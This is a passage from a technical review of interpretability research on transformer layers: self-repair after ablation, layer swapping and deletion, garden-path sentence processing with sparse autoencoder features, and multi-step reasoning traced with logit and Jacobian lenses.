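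The residual stream suggests an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing results. If layers 16 to 20 add 2 points to the score of "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 5 points to "Paris" can change the answer without changing those later layers. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues point out that the mismatch doesn't refute causal tracing either, because tracing finds vectors that carry a fact, while editing finds weights that can override it. The mismatch favours neither ordered stages nor overlapping refinement, in which many layers each partly improve the same result.

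Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, where blocking feed-forward outputs had the largest effect relative to blocking attention. It also compares the results of editing eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts. That comparison is better evidence for where to edit than the trace is.

### Self-repair after an ablation

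Ablation has a different problem, because later layers can change their output in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers recompute.

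For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect of losing its own contribution. The total should usually be at least as large, because removing a layer may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

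At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 points to the answer causes a net loss of only 0.6 points. A researcher who ranked layers by ablation alone would greatly underestimate that layer's contribution. The repair also makes "the layer that produced the answer" ambiguous, since layer 18 made this contribution in the intact run but layer 20 could make much of it once layer 18 is removed.

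Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text, removing one attention head at a time. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{final score} - \Delta\text{direct effect of the head}$$

If removing a head that contributed 0.5 to the correct token's score lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

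Some of this repair happens without any other component taking over. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. If the remaining vector grows by 2% and the correct token's score was 15, the score rises by about 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that such rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

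Repair also comes from components that were cancelling part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, again without anything replacing the head.

When a model has to repeat a name from earlier in a sentence, certain heads copy the name to the last position. If a researcher removes those heads, "backup" heads in later layers start copying it. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copied the name when given the vector that the earlier heads normally read. They suggest that some tasks work like a request that stays open until a head has handled it.

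That favours overlapping refinement for those tasks, since layers at different depths can do the same job, but it may not apply to all tasks. Heads that attend to the previous token, or continue a sequence from earlier in the text, did not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal, but it would fit a model in which a few early steps are fixed and later ones are more flexible.

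### Corrections in undamaged models

All this evidence comes from disrupted models, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in ordinary runs in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the directions of the vectors that different layers add, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Each layer partly undid what the previous one had added, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

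To test whether a layer opposes the previous layer in response to its output, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the earlier layer's contribution before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the missing contribution, much as in self-repair.

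The next layer's correction also varied by direction, cancelling the whole contribution along some directions and increasing it by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. In a hypothetical example, at "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only "millions". They did not test this explanation.

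A probe or lens may detect a feature at layer 12, for example, that layer 13 deletes before most of the network can use it. The layers seem to refine a representation more than they carry out a series of finished steps. But their order still matters locally, because a layer can only correct what the previous one has already written.

### Removing and swapping whole layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. If every layer performed an essential step, each deletion should have caused serious damage.

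Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and also swapped neighbouring layers. Except when the changes were at the ends of the network, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two broke the Pythia models but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged.

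Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Detokenisation** | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention is more local in early layers, and the model fails without the first layer |
| **Feature engineering** | Build up information about the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
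| **Prediction ensembling** | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way up |
| **Residual sharpening** | Remove unwanted candidates and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

This is better direct evidence for ordered layers than a list of probing scores, because the same trends appear in several families of models and some of those trends concern what the components do. The divisions between the stages are still less secure than the table suggests. Deletion mainly separates the ends of the network from the middle. The division between the second and third stages relies partly on the logit lens, which can show a sudden change when the vectors have only become easier to read.

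Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, stages can overlap and particular tokens may follow a different course. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, keeps the range of 72 to 95% and the four stages, which it reports across diverse model families. Neither version tests whether grammar comes before meaning. The stages run from tokens to context to predictions, and grammar and meaning could both contribute throughout.

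### Why the middle tolerates changes

Most swaps of neighbouring layers would barely disturb a model that works in stages, so the swap results don't show that the middle layers have no real order. If a 32-layer model had four stages, only three of its 31 pairs of neighbouring layers would cross a boundary between stages. The other 28 swaps would exchange two layers within the same stage.

A model can depend on the order of its layers even if swapping any two neighbouring layers doesn't change its prediction. In the five-layer toy model from earlier, layer 1 records whether the verb is "signed" or "arrived", and layer 3 uses that cue to adjust the score. Swapping any two neighbours doesn't change the final prediction for either verb. But if layers 1 and 3 are swapped, layer 3 runs before the cue exists, and the final score is zero for both verbs.

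Refinement would also explain why transformers tolerate the removal or reordering of middle layers. If each middle layer makes a small improvement to a shared vector, removing one loses little, and swapping two often gives the same result. The residual stream contributes to this tolerance under both explanations. In the simplified linear network that Chen and colleagues describe, half of all routes from input to output skip any given layer, so removing that layer leaves them intact.

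The damage caused by removing the first or last layer also fits both accounts. If the network works in stages, the first layer matters because every later stage depends on it, and the last because no layer remains to finish its work. If the network works by refinement, the first layer puts the tokens into a form that the middle layers can improve, and the last turns the result into scores. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as more like an extension of the starting vectors than an ordinary layer. Removing it also gives the rest of the network vectors unlike any it received in training, so the resulting collapse may be weak evidence of what the layer normally does.

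Larger rearrangements are a better test because they can move a layer across a supposed boundary. Curth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sun and colleagues as evidence that models can tolerate some shuffling and removal of layers without much loss. This supports overlapping refinement in the shuffled part of the network, but the result may not apply to every layer or task. Meng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that exchanging layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues wrote that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a model. Both statements could be true if only large exchanges do serious damage.

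The results may also depend on the model. GPT-2 was among the most tolerant models that Lad and colleagues tested, perhaps because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It is also one of two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers. In a model where a layer does correct the one before it, swapping the two puts the correction before the contribution it corrects, so GPT-2's tolerance may be a poor guide to newer models.

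Average accuracy can also stay high when particular abilities are damaged. Suppose 5% of tokens can be predicted only by carrying out two steps in the right order, and the rest can be predicted from common word patterns. Swapping two layers could ruin all of the difficult predictions and still lower accuracy by at most five percentage points. Researchers who test on ordinary text whether a model tolerates such swaps therefore also need to test it on a task that requires ordered steps.

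### Whether later layers compute anything new

According to Curth and colleagues, tests by Csordás, Manning and Potts in 2025 showed that the first half of a model makes much larger additions to the residual stream than the second half, and that skipping a late layer changes predictions less than skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that later layers combine intermediate results when a question requires several steps. They concluded that deeper models do not use their extra layers for new kinds of computation.

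This is evidence that the second half of the network refines predictions, with later layers mostly adjusting a prediction that earlier ones have made possible. It is weaker evidence about the first half, which could still contain ordered steps. A small addition can also matter a lot if it changes which of two close candidates ranks first, as additions from the last layers sometimes do.

Csordás and colleagues averaged their depth scores over all the tokens in each generated answer, which could hide the use of extra layers on a few of them. If one token in 20 used six more layers for a hard question than for an easy one, the average would rise by only 0.3 layers. Curth and colleagues avoided this with their family-relations questions, which have one-word answers.

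The patching experiments changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time to see whether the original answer came back. When the chain of relations was longer, models generally used more layers to bring the information together and tended to start earlier. The experiments used at most 30 stories for each combination of model and chain length, so small differences between models may not be reliable. Still, the results suggest that average measures miss some of the ways models adapt their use of depth.

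### What patching adds to probes and lenses

Patching can also track information as it moves from one position to another. Suppose restoring the vector at "brother" brings back the original answer up to layer 12 but not after layer 16, while restoring the vector at the last position works only from layer 20. By layer 16, then, the answer no longer depends on the information at "brother", and by layer 20 the information it does depend on has reached the last position. A probe could find the relation at both positions in every layer, because old copies stay in the residual stream, but it would not show which copy the answer still depended on.

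A lens cannot show this either. Patching also requires only two runs that differ in the right way, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the model encodes the information.

However, patching a whole vector transfers everything in it. If restoring layer 15 at the end of "Needle" brings back "Seattle", the vector might contain the city itself, or only the identity of the building, which later layers can use to retrieve the city. Meng and colleagues also had to hold the feed-forward blocks fixed to distinguish these possibilities. If restoring an early vector works only when a later component can respond to it, that component must be using something the vector supplies. This is evidence that the later step depends on the earlier one, and neither a decodable label nor a rising lens score can provide it.

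Testing whether meaning influences grammar requires a narrower change, such as altering only the information that evidence is inanimate in "The evidence examined ...". Researchers have made such changes to the internal features behind each reading of an ambiguous sentence, and have swapped single intermediate concepts in questions that take several steps to answer.

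## How language models process garden-path sentences

Researchers compared language models with human readers before they looked inside the models. In 2019, Futrell and colleagues treated neural language models as participants in a psycholinguistic experiment. The model gets the same matched sentences as people do, and its surprisal at the disambiguating word stands in for a reading time. Most of the later work uses three kinds of garden path:

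| Type | Example | First reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement clause | The girl found the lamb remained calm | She found a lamb | She found that the lamb stayed calm |
| Missing comma | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | She attacked the lamb | She attacked, and the lamb stayed calm |
| Reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | She fed a lamb | Someone fed her lamb, and she stayed calm |

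Models tend to assign "remained" a lower probability in these sentences than in controls with "that", a comma or "who was" added, but the difference is far too small to explain how much human readers slow down.

### A shortfall in surprisal

Self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, published by Huang and colleagues in 2024, show that reduced relatives slowed readers the most and complement clauses the least. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that GPT-2's surprisal underpredicts the slowdown for reduced relatives. People took over 300 milliseconds longer than in the control sentences to read the disambiguating word and the two words after it, while GPT-2's surprisal over those words was only about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences from the same experiment, each extra bit added roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time, so its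 surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

This conversion from bits to milliseconds comes from van Schijndel and Linzen (2021). If surprisal explains all reading difficulty, each bit should slow reading by the same amount in every sentence. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds requires 150 extra bits, which would make the three words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable than in the control. Training on next-word prediction penalises probabilities that low, because such words do sometimes occur.

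Timkey and colleagues tested whether models are less surprised because they keep more readings open than people do. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word from an explicit tree built over the words so far. This let them choose how many trees contribute to a prediction:

$$P(\text{next word}) = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{trees kept}} P(\text{next word} \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability of tree *s* given the words so far. Suppose the wrong reading has a probability of 0.9 and gives "remained" a probability of 0.001, while the right reading has a probability of 0.1 and gives it 0.2. If the parser keeps both readings, the word's probability is 0.0209 and its surprisal is 5.6 bits. If the parser has dropped the right reading, the probability is 0.001 and the surprisal is 10 bits. The difference is 4.4 bits, or about 9 milliseconds of reading time.

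The experiment had a similar result. Across 20 trained networks and limits from 1 to 1,000 trees, the garden-path effect was largest with roughly 2 to 10 trees, but it was still far smaller than the human one. It was smallest with a single tree, because the parser's one tree was often poor even for the control sentence, which made "remained" surprising in both versions. Timkey and colleagues also forced the networks to use only trees with the wrong reading, which made "remained" ungrammatical. The networks still did not assign the word a near-zero probability, and the effect was still much too small.

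This is good evidence that the number of readings does not cause the shortfall, at least in these networks, which are not transformers. Timkey and colleagues conclude that an explanation will need a further mechanism, such as reanalysis. An earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and co-workers supports this conclusion. Surprisal could account for the delay on trials where readers did not look back from the disambiguating word, but it greatly underpredicted how often they looked back.

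### Other probabilities and other measures

Another possibility is that surprisal is the right measure and the models have the wrong probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal would match human reading times on garden-path sentences. They tested it on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and disambiguating regions differed from those used in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% of the human slowdown just after the disambiguating word for reduced relatives, 19% for complement clauses and 15% for missing commas. After fine-tuning, it predicted 73%, 83% and 73%.

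Fine-tuning on one type of garden-path sentence also improved predictions for the other two, so the model had not just memorised a construction. It also got better at predicting reading times for ordinary text, but worse at predicting the text itself. On one set of stories, its perplexity rose from 53 to 80.

People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and many researchers attribute this to memory rather than prediction. As a check on their method, Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned on such sentences and reproduced at most 22% of the difference. The method therefore can't reproduce every reading difficulty, at least with this little data.

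This result weakens the argument that surprisal must be wrong because existing models underpredict garden paths. It is less convincing as support for surprisal, since the researchers fitted the probabilities to the reading times that surprisal is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that a theory that allows any probabilities may be impossible to refute. They also didn't examine what changed inside GPT-2, so the fine-tuned model may or may not be doing something like reanalysis.

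Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, keep the idea that readers update probabilities but count only the update to grammatical structure. In one version of their measure, a word's surprisal has two parts:

$$\text{surprisal} = \text{change in beliefs about structure} + \text{remaining surprise at the word}$$

"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" require similar structural updates, but "table" is more surprising even after accounting for that update. Zhou and colleagues trained a parser to give probabilities to whole trees after each word and measured how much those probabilities shifted. Of the measures they tested, only this one ranked the three types of garden-path sentence in the same order of difficulty as human readers.

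With three types, though, a measure has a one in six chance of ordering them correctly by luck, and other choices of grammar and formula often failed to match the human pattern in preliminary tests. The measure also underpredicted the size of the slowdown. It did no better than simpler measures at explaining which sentences of the same type were harder, so it may mainly distinguish between the three types.

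Riccio and Maturo describe 2026 work by Kuribayashi and co-workers in which the change in a word's probability between the first and last layers helped explain reading times for garden-path sentences, beyond what final surprisal explained. This suggests that the earlier layers contain information relevant to human reading difficulty, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

### The features behind each reading

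Hanna and Mueller studied the computation directly in the six-layer Pythia-70m and the larger Gemma-2-2b. They began with 72 sentence openings, 24 of each type, and compared the probability of a comma or full stop with that of "was". They dropped the reduced relatives after this first test because Pythia gave little probability to either continuation in versions that allow only the correct reading, such as "The woman shown the mail". It favoured "to", which doesn't distinguish the readings.

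Pythia preferred the misleading reading of "After the politician signed the bill", but it preferred the correct reading when the ambiguity involved a complement clause, as in "The guitarist knew the song", which can continue with "was". People also find the complement-clause type easier.

To find out what produced these preferences, Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. For a vector **x**, the features **f** and the reconstructed vector are

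$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices *W* and constants **b** so that a few active features reproduce the vector as closely as possible. Features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things.

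They then estimated how much each feature affects the preference *m*, the difference in probability between the two continuations. Switching off thousands of features one by one would be slow, so they multiplied a feature's activation *a* by the slope of *m* with respect to it:

$$\text{estimated effect} = a \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

A feature with an activation of 0.4 and a slope of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.2. Because the slope can change as the feature weakens, the researchers averaged the slope over several activations between zero and the actual value. In Pythia, they kept the features with an effect above 0.1, 65 for the missing-comma sentences and 155 for the complement clauses, and worked out by hand what each one responds to.

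Most of the features were word detectors, which respond to a single word. Nearly all of these were in the starting vectors or the first two layers. Features that respond to grammatical roles appeared in later layers. One in layer 3 (counting from 0) responds to the subjects of embedded clauses. Two in layer 4 respond to places where a subordinate clause could end and to nouns that are objects or follow a preposition. Gemma's features showed a similar progression.

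Some features that influenced which reading the models favored had no sensible connection to that choice. For example, a detector for "the" affected which reading was favored in Pythia's output, although "the" fits both equally well. The models therefore did not rely on grammar alone.

### Reversing the preferred reading

Hanna and Mueller tested their interpretations by changing the features during a run. At "bill", they set Pythia's subject detectors to a high value and its object detectors to zero. They also changed the clause-end detectors so that the first clause appeared to end at "signed" instead of "bill". Pythia then preferred "was". The opposite change made it prefer the misleading reading of the complement sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The results were the same on nearly 8,000 more sentences of each type.

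This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because changing the features had the effects expected from their labels. The result in Gemma was less clear. For the complement sentences, the intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and cut that of "was" to about one in a billion. This made the full stop far more likely than "was", but over 99% of the probability still went to other tokens. The features can therefore control which of the two chosen tokens is more likely without restoring a normal misreading of the sentence.

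The selected features also give an incomplete account of the original preference. Hanna and Mueller measured this with faithfulness, which compares the preference when only the selected features remain active with the preference of the full model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{selected features}) - m(\text{no features})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no features})}$$

Here *m* is the difference in scores before conversion to probabilities, and the ratio is averaged over sentences. A value of 1 means the selected features reproduce the model's preference. In Pythia, the value was 0.20 for complement clauses and 3.48 for missing commas. In Gemma, the values were 0.07 and 0.23, respectively.

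The figure of 3.48 means the selected features produce a preference about three and a half times as strong as the model's own, so the selection must leave out many features that weaken the preference. Bringing the figure close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The early-to-late progression therefore describes the most influential features, and we can't rule out that many weaker grammatical features appear earlier.

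### Two readings at once

At the end of an ambiguous opening, Pythia's features for the two readings had average activations of 0.27 to 0.41, and more than half of the features for each reading were active. These values are substantial because most features are zero on most text.

The average shares for the two readings both exceed half, which would be impossible if every sentence activated the features for only one reading. So at least some sentences must have activated both kinds. This makes it unlikely that the model adopts one reading for some sentences and the other for the rest, a pattern that averages could hide, as average reading times can.

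It's harder to say whether two active features amount to two competing parses. The clause-end detector responds wherever a clause *could* end, so it can be active at "bill" even if the model hasn't built a complete structure in which the clause ends there. To predict the next token, the model needs to give probability to both a comma and "was", which may require only a record of what can follow.

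Hanna and Mueller looked for the structures with structural probes, which use internal vectors to predict how words in a sentence relate. Their probe takes the vectors for two words and estimates the probabilities that the first depends on the second, that the second depends on the first, and that they are unrelated. "Bill" is the object of "signed" in the misleading reading but unrelated to it in the correct one.

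In both sentence types, the probes assigned moderate probability to each reading at every layer except the last, where the probe worked badly. They favoured the object relation in sentences with a missing comma and no relation in sentences with a complement clause, which matches the model's predictions. If Pythia had settled on one reading partway up the network, we would expect the other reading's probability to fall towards zero from that layer on, but the probes show no such drop at the word "bill".

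A further test weakens this evidence. The probes also gave some probability to both readings in sentences with "rejected" or "arrived", where only one is grammatical, and they performed worst on "arrived". Part of the apparent ambiguity therefore comes from the probes or from the model's imperfect grammar. However, the features that influenced the probes overlapped with those that influenced Pythia's predictions far more than expected by chance. In the layers with clear grammatical features, the probes' most influential features included 35 to 45% of those selected for predictions, so the two methods seem to detect some of the same information.

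*Priors in Time* (2025) gives another reason for caution about features. It compares standard sparse autoencoders with a method that separates what earlier tokens predict about a vector from what the current token adds. In the middle of Gemma-2-2b, the standard features grouped the words of sentences like "The old man the boat" by the misleading reading, in which "man" is a noun. The part predicted from earlier tokens grouped them by the correct reading, in which "man" is a verb.

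The paper also reports that similarities in the context-based part stayed about the same across 50 garden-path sentences and 50 controls, and cites this as evidence that this part represents the ambiguity. But the similarities would be just as stable if it didn't represent the ambiguity at all. It is safer to conclude that the reading a researcher finds can depend on how the method divides the vector.

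### After the disambiguating word

Human readers often keep traces of a misreading after finishing a sentence. Hanna and Mueller asked whether a model repairs its first analysis or builds another. They gave it complete sentences, such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", each followed by a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?". Pythia scored exactly 50% because it often gave the same answer whatever the question, so they continued with Gemma. Gemma scored 83.3% on sentences with complement clauses and 70.9% on those with missing commas.

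A GPT-style model can't revise its vectors at earlier words, so repair here means that later positions select or override the grammatical features stored in those vectors. Reanalysis means that later positions ignore those features and build new grammatical ones from the words. Neither description fitted Gemma well. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its predictions at the ambiguous point (0% for complement clauses and 0.2% for missing commas), and the new features weren't grammatical. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of these normally respond to phrases like "Of course".

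We should expect some of the low overlap because the method selects the features with the largest effect on a particular pair of output tokens, and the first analysis compared punctuation with "was" while the second compared "Yes" with "No". If grammatical features contributed to the answer only through a long chain of other features, their individual effects might fall below the threshold.

Switching features off is a more direct test of reuse, and it mostly had little effect. But removing ten features that favour the misreading of reduced relatives raised accuracy on the missing-comma questions from 70.9% to 79.2%, and removing ten that favour the correct reading lowered it to 60.4%. Both changes are in the direction expected if the model reuses features from reduced relatives in missing-comma sentences. However, there were only two questions for each of 24 sentences, so the changes amount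 to four and five answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heavy reliance on these features than against any reuse of them.

Work on larger models has mostly measured behaviour. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, found that people and language models both struggle with particular grammatical complexities in garden-path sentences, and that paraphrasing and image-generation tasks gave similar results to comprehension questions. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, scored 46.8% on garden-path structures and 93.7% on other difficult structures. Cao and Schuler (2025) studied how models continue a sentence after the disambiguating text. According to the summary in Baitalik and Datta's *Garden Path Recovery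 in Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), they found that larger models do not necessarily resolve the ambiguity better.

Models that write out their reasoning can also revisit a sentence, because the text they generate re-enters the network at the first layer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning, on average, about sentences like "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" than about versions with the clauses reversed. The difference was small, and some of the garden-path prompts produced extremely long answers. The longer reasoning resembles a reader going back over a sentence, but we can't tell from length alone whether the extra text corrected a misreading.

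### What the early-to-late gradient implies

Pythia's features change with depth, from individual words to grammatical roles. We should expect this order in any transformer that parses, however it combines grammar and meaning. The starting vectors contain little besides the word itself, and deciding whether "bill" could be an object requires information from "signed", which reaches "bill" only through attention. The order is therefore little evidence for a small version of the staged model, in which the network looks up words and then parses them.

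Pythia's features become more abstract with depth, but this gradient doesn't show that the model chooses a reading. In the later layers, where Pythia has features for subjects and objects, both sets are active at once, so the ambiguity stays open. This looks more like ranked-parallel parsing than like Frazier's single-structure parsing, since the model favours one reading without discarding the other.

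Comparing layers by vector distance has a similar limit. Baitalik and Datta measured how far a model's vector at the disambiguating word moves from its counterpart in a control sentence. Excluding the starting vectors, the distance peaked at deeper layers in two GPT-2 models than in BERT-type models. The peak isn't necessarily the layer where GPT-2 reanalyses the sentence, because the earlier words in the two sentences also differ, and the distance reflects every effect of that difference, whether or not it involves a new structure. Unlike GPT-2, BERT-type models can also use the words that follow the disambiguating word.

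None of this shows that Pythia processes language interactively in the psycholinguists' sense. Hanna and Mueller varied whether the verb can take an object, grammatical information that even a staged parser may use. They also didn't use interventions to test the links between early and late features, so we don't know what information the role detectors get from the word detectors.

Their features would allow a more direct test with a noun that is an implausible object of the verb, as in "After the politician signed the weather ...". If meaning shapes the analysis from the start, the object detectors should respond less to "weather" than to "bill" in the first layer where they appear. If grammar comes first, they should respond equally to both nouns in that layer and differ only in a later one. None of these studies reports that comparison.

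## Multi-step reasoning, where ordered layers have the best evidence

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then look up its number of legs. If it takes both steps in a single pass, the layer that uses "spider" must come after the layer that produced it, because a layer's output can't reach lower layers. Grammar and plausibility don't depend on each other in this way, since the starting vectors can already contain cues to both. Layerwise claims are therefore most likely to hold for questions with several steps.

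A model might skip the steps, though, by learning to associate "legs" and "webs" with "8" without ever representing a spider. To show that the steps happen in order, researchers need to find the intermediate result inside the model and show that the answer depends on it. They also need to show that the model uses this result at an earlier layer than the one where the answer appears.

### Two-step recall and back-patching

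In 2024, Biran and colleagues studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They found that models identified Lennon in early layers and solved the full question only in later ones.

This order can cause mistakes. Suppose a model stores facts about spouses in layers 10 to 20. If it doesn't identify Lennon until layer 22, the layers it needs to look up Ono have already run. To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues moved a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the model continue from there, a method they called back-patching. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such move produced the right answer.

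That figure is based on lenient scoring, which counts a question as solved if any choice of layers worked. The extra processing might also help by itself. Lepori and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment with "bank", but that was a different task.

Other researchers have shown that the answer depends on the intermediate result. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate entity in the middle layers, then changed the answer by patching along the directions they found with the lens. Zahedi and colleagues similarly swapped the state in questions about Dallas. The next question is whether the intermediate result takes effect at an earlier depth than the answer.

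### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They wanted a lens that would show concepts a model is holding at a given layer, including ones it isn't about to output. Their Jacobian lens starts from a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes how this change alters the final vector at the same position or a later one, *t*′. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

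$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

A vector for "spider" makes the word "spider" more likely in many contexts, but it makes "8" more likely only when the text asks about legs. The averaging should therefore keep the effect on "spider" and largely remove the effect on "8".

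If *J* leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary logit lens. The tuned lens tends to show the answer early because it is trained to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a question that required identifying Mars and then its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered as percentages of the network's depth). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, so a researcher who used only that lens would have seen an early decision and no steps.

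The Jacobian lens can also detect information before the model uses it. In the earlier five-layer toy model, raising the cue by 1 after layer 1 raises the final score by 3. The lens would therefore favour the comma at layer 1, although no layer has read the cue yet. Like any other evidence that something is decodable, a sequence of lens readings needs support from interventions.

The lens may also work poorly in small models. In a replication on GPT-2 small, it ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, and only slightly. These results count less against the lens because Gurnee and colleagues had also found it worse at predicting the next token through most of the network. But the replication found the same disadvantage for tokens up to five places ahead, where a lens built from effects on later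 positions ought to do well. It didn't test whether either lens could recover the intermediate steps of a problem, and models this small may not take many.

### Intermediate results at successive depths

The clearest example of ordered steps comes from Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model correctly answered 49, which it could reach by computing 21 and then 42. At the last position, the Jacobian lens ranked none of these numbers highly in the first third of the network. All three then rose together until around layer 71, then separated. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

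Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He found the arithmetic result particularly convincing because the numbers appeared in different bands of layers and in the predicted order. But he pointed out that the researchers sampled only 25 evenly spaced layers, or about one every four points on their scale, which makes it less clear how sharply the bands divide. The gap between where 21 and 42 appear is therefore only about two samples wide.

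The three numbers also rise together, whereas in a strict pipeline there should be no sign of 42 until the model has finished computing 21. In a cascade like McClelland's, all three could start rising early and still peak in order. Alternatively, the model may represent early on that it needs a two-digit number, which would raise all three. The lens rankings alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

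Activation patching supports the order independently of the rankings. Gurnee and colleagues report that the depths where patching affected the calculation matched those where the lens showed the numbers. Nanda adds that the same bands appeared with vectors computed without the lens, from average differences between activations. The lens is therefore unlikely to have created the order. But Nanda describes the lens as a way to find the variables a model stores, which reveals little about how the model computes them; for example, it shows that 42 follows 21 but not which components do the doubling.

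Intermediate results can also appear in order when the model isn't about to output an answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", before the last layers switched to the word's ending.

### Swapping an intermediate concept or the answer

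To test whether answers depend on these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the network. The lens gives a direction for each token. With the directions for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix *V*, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

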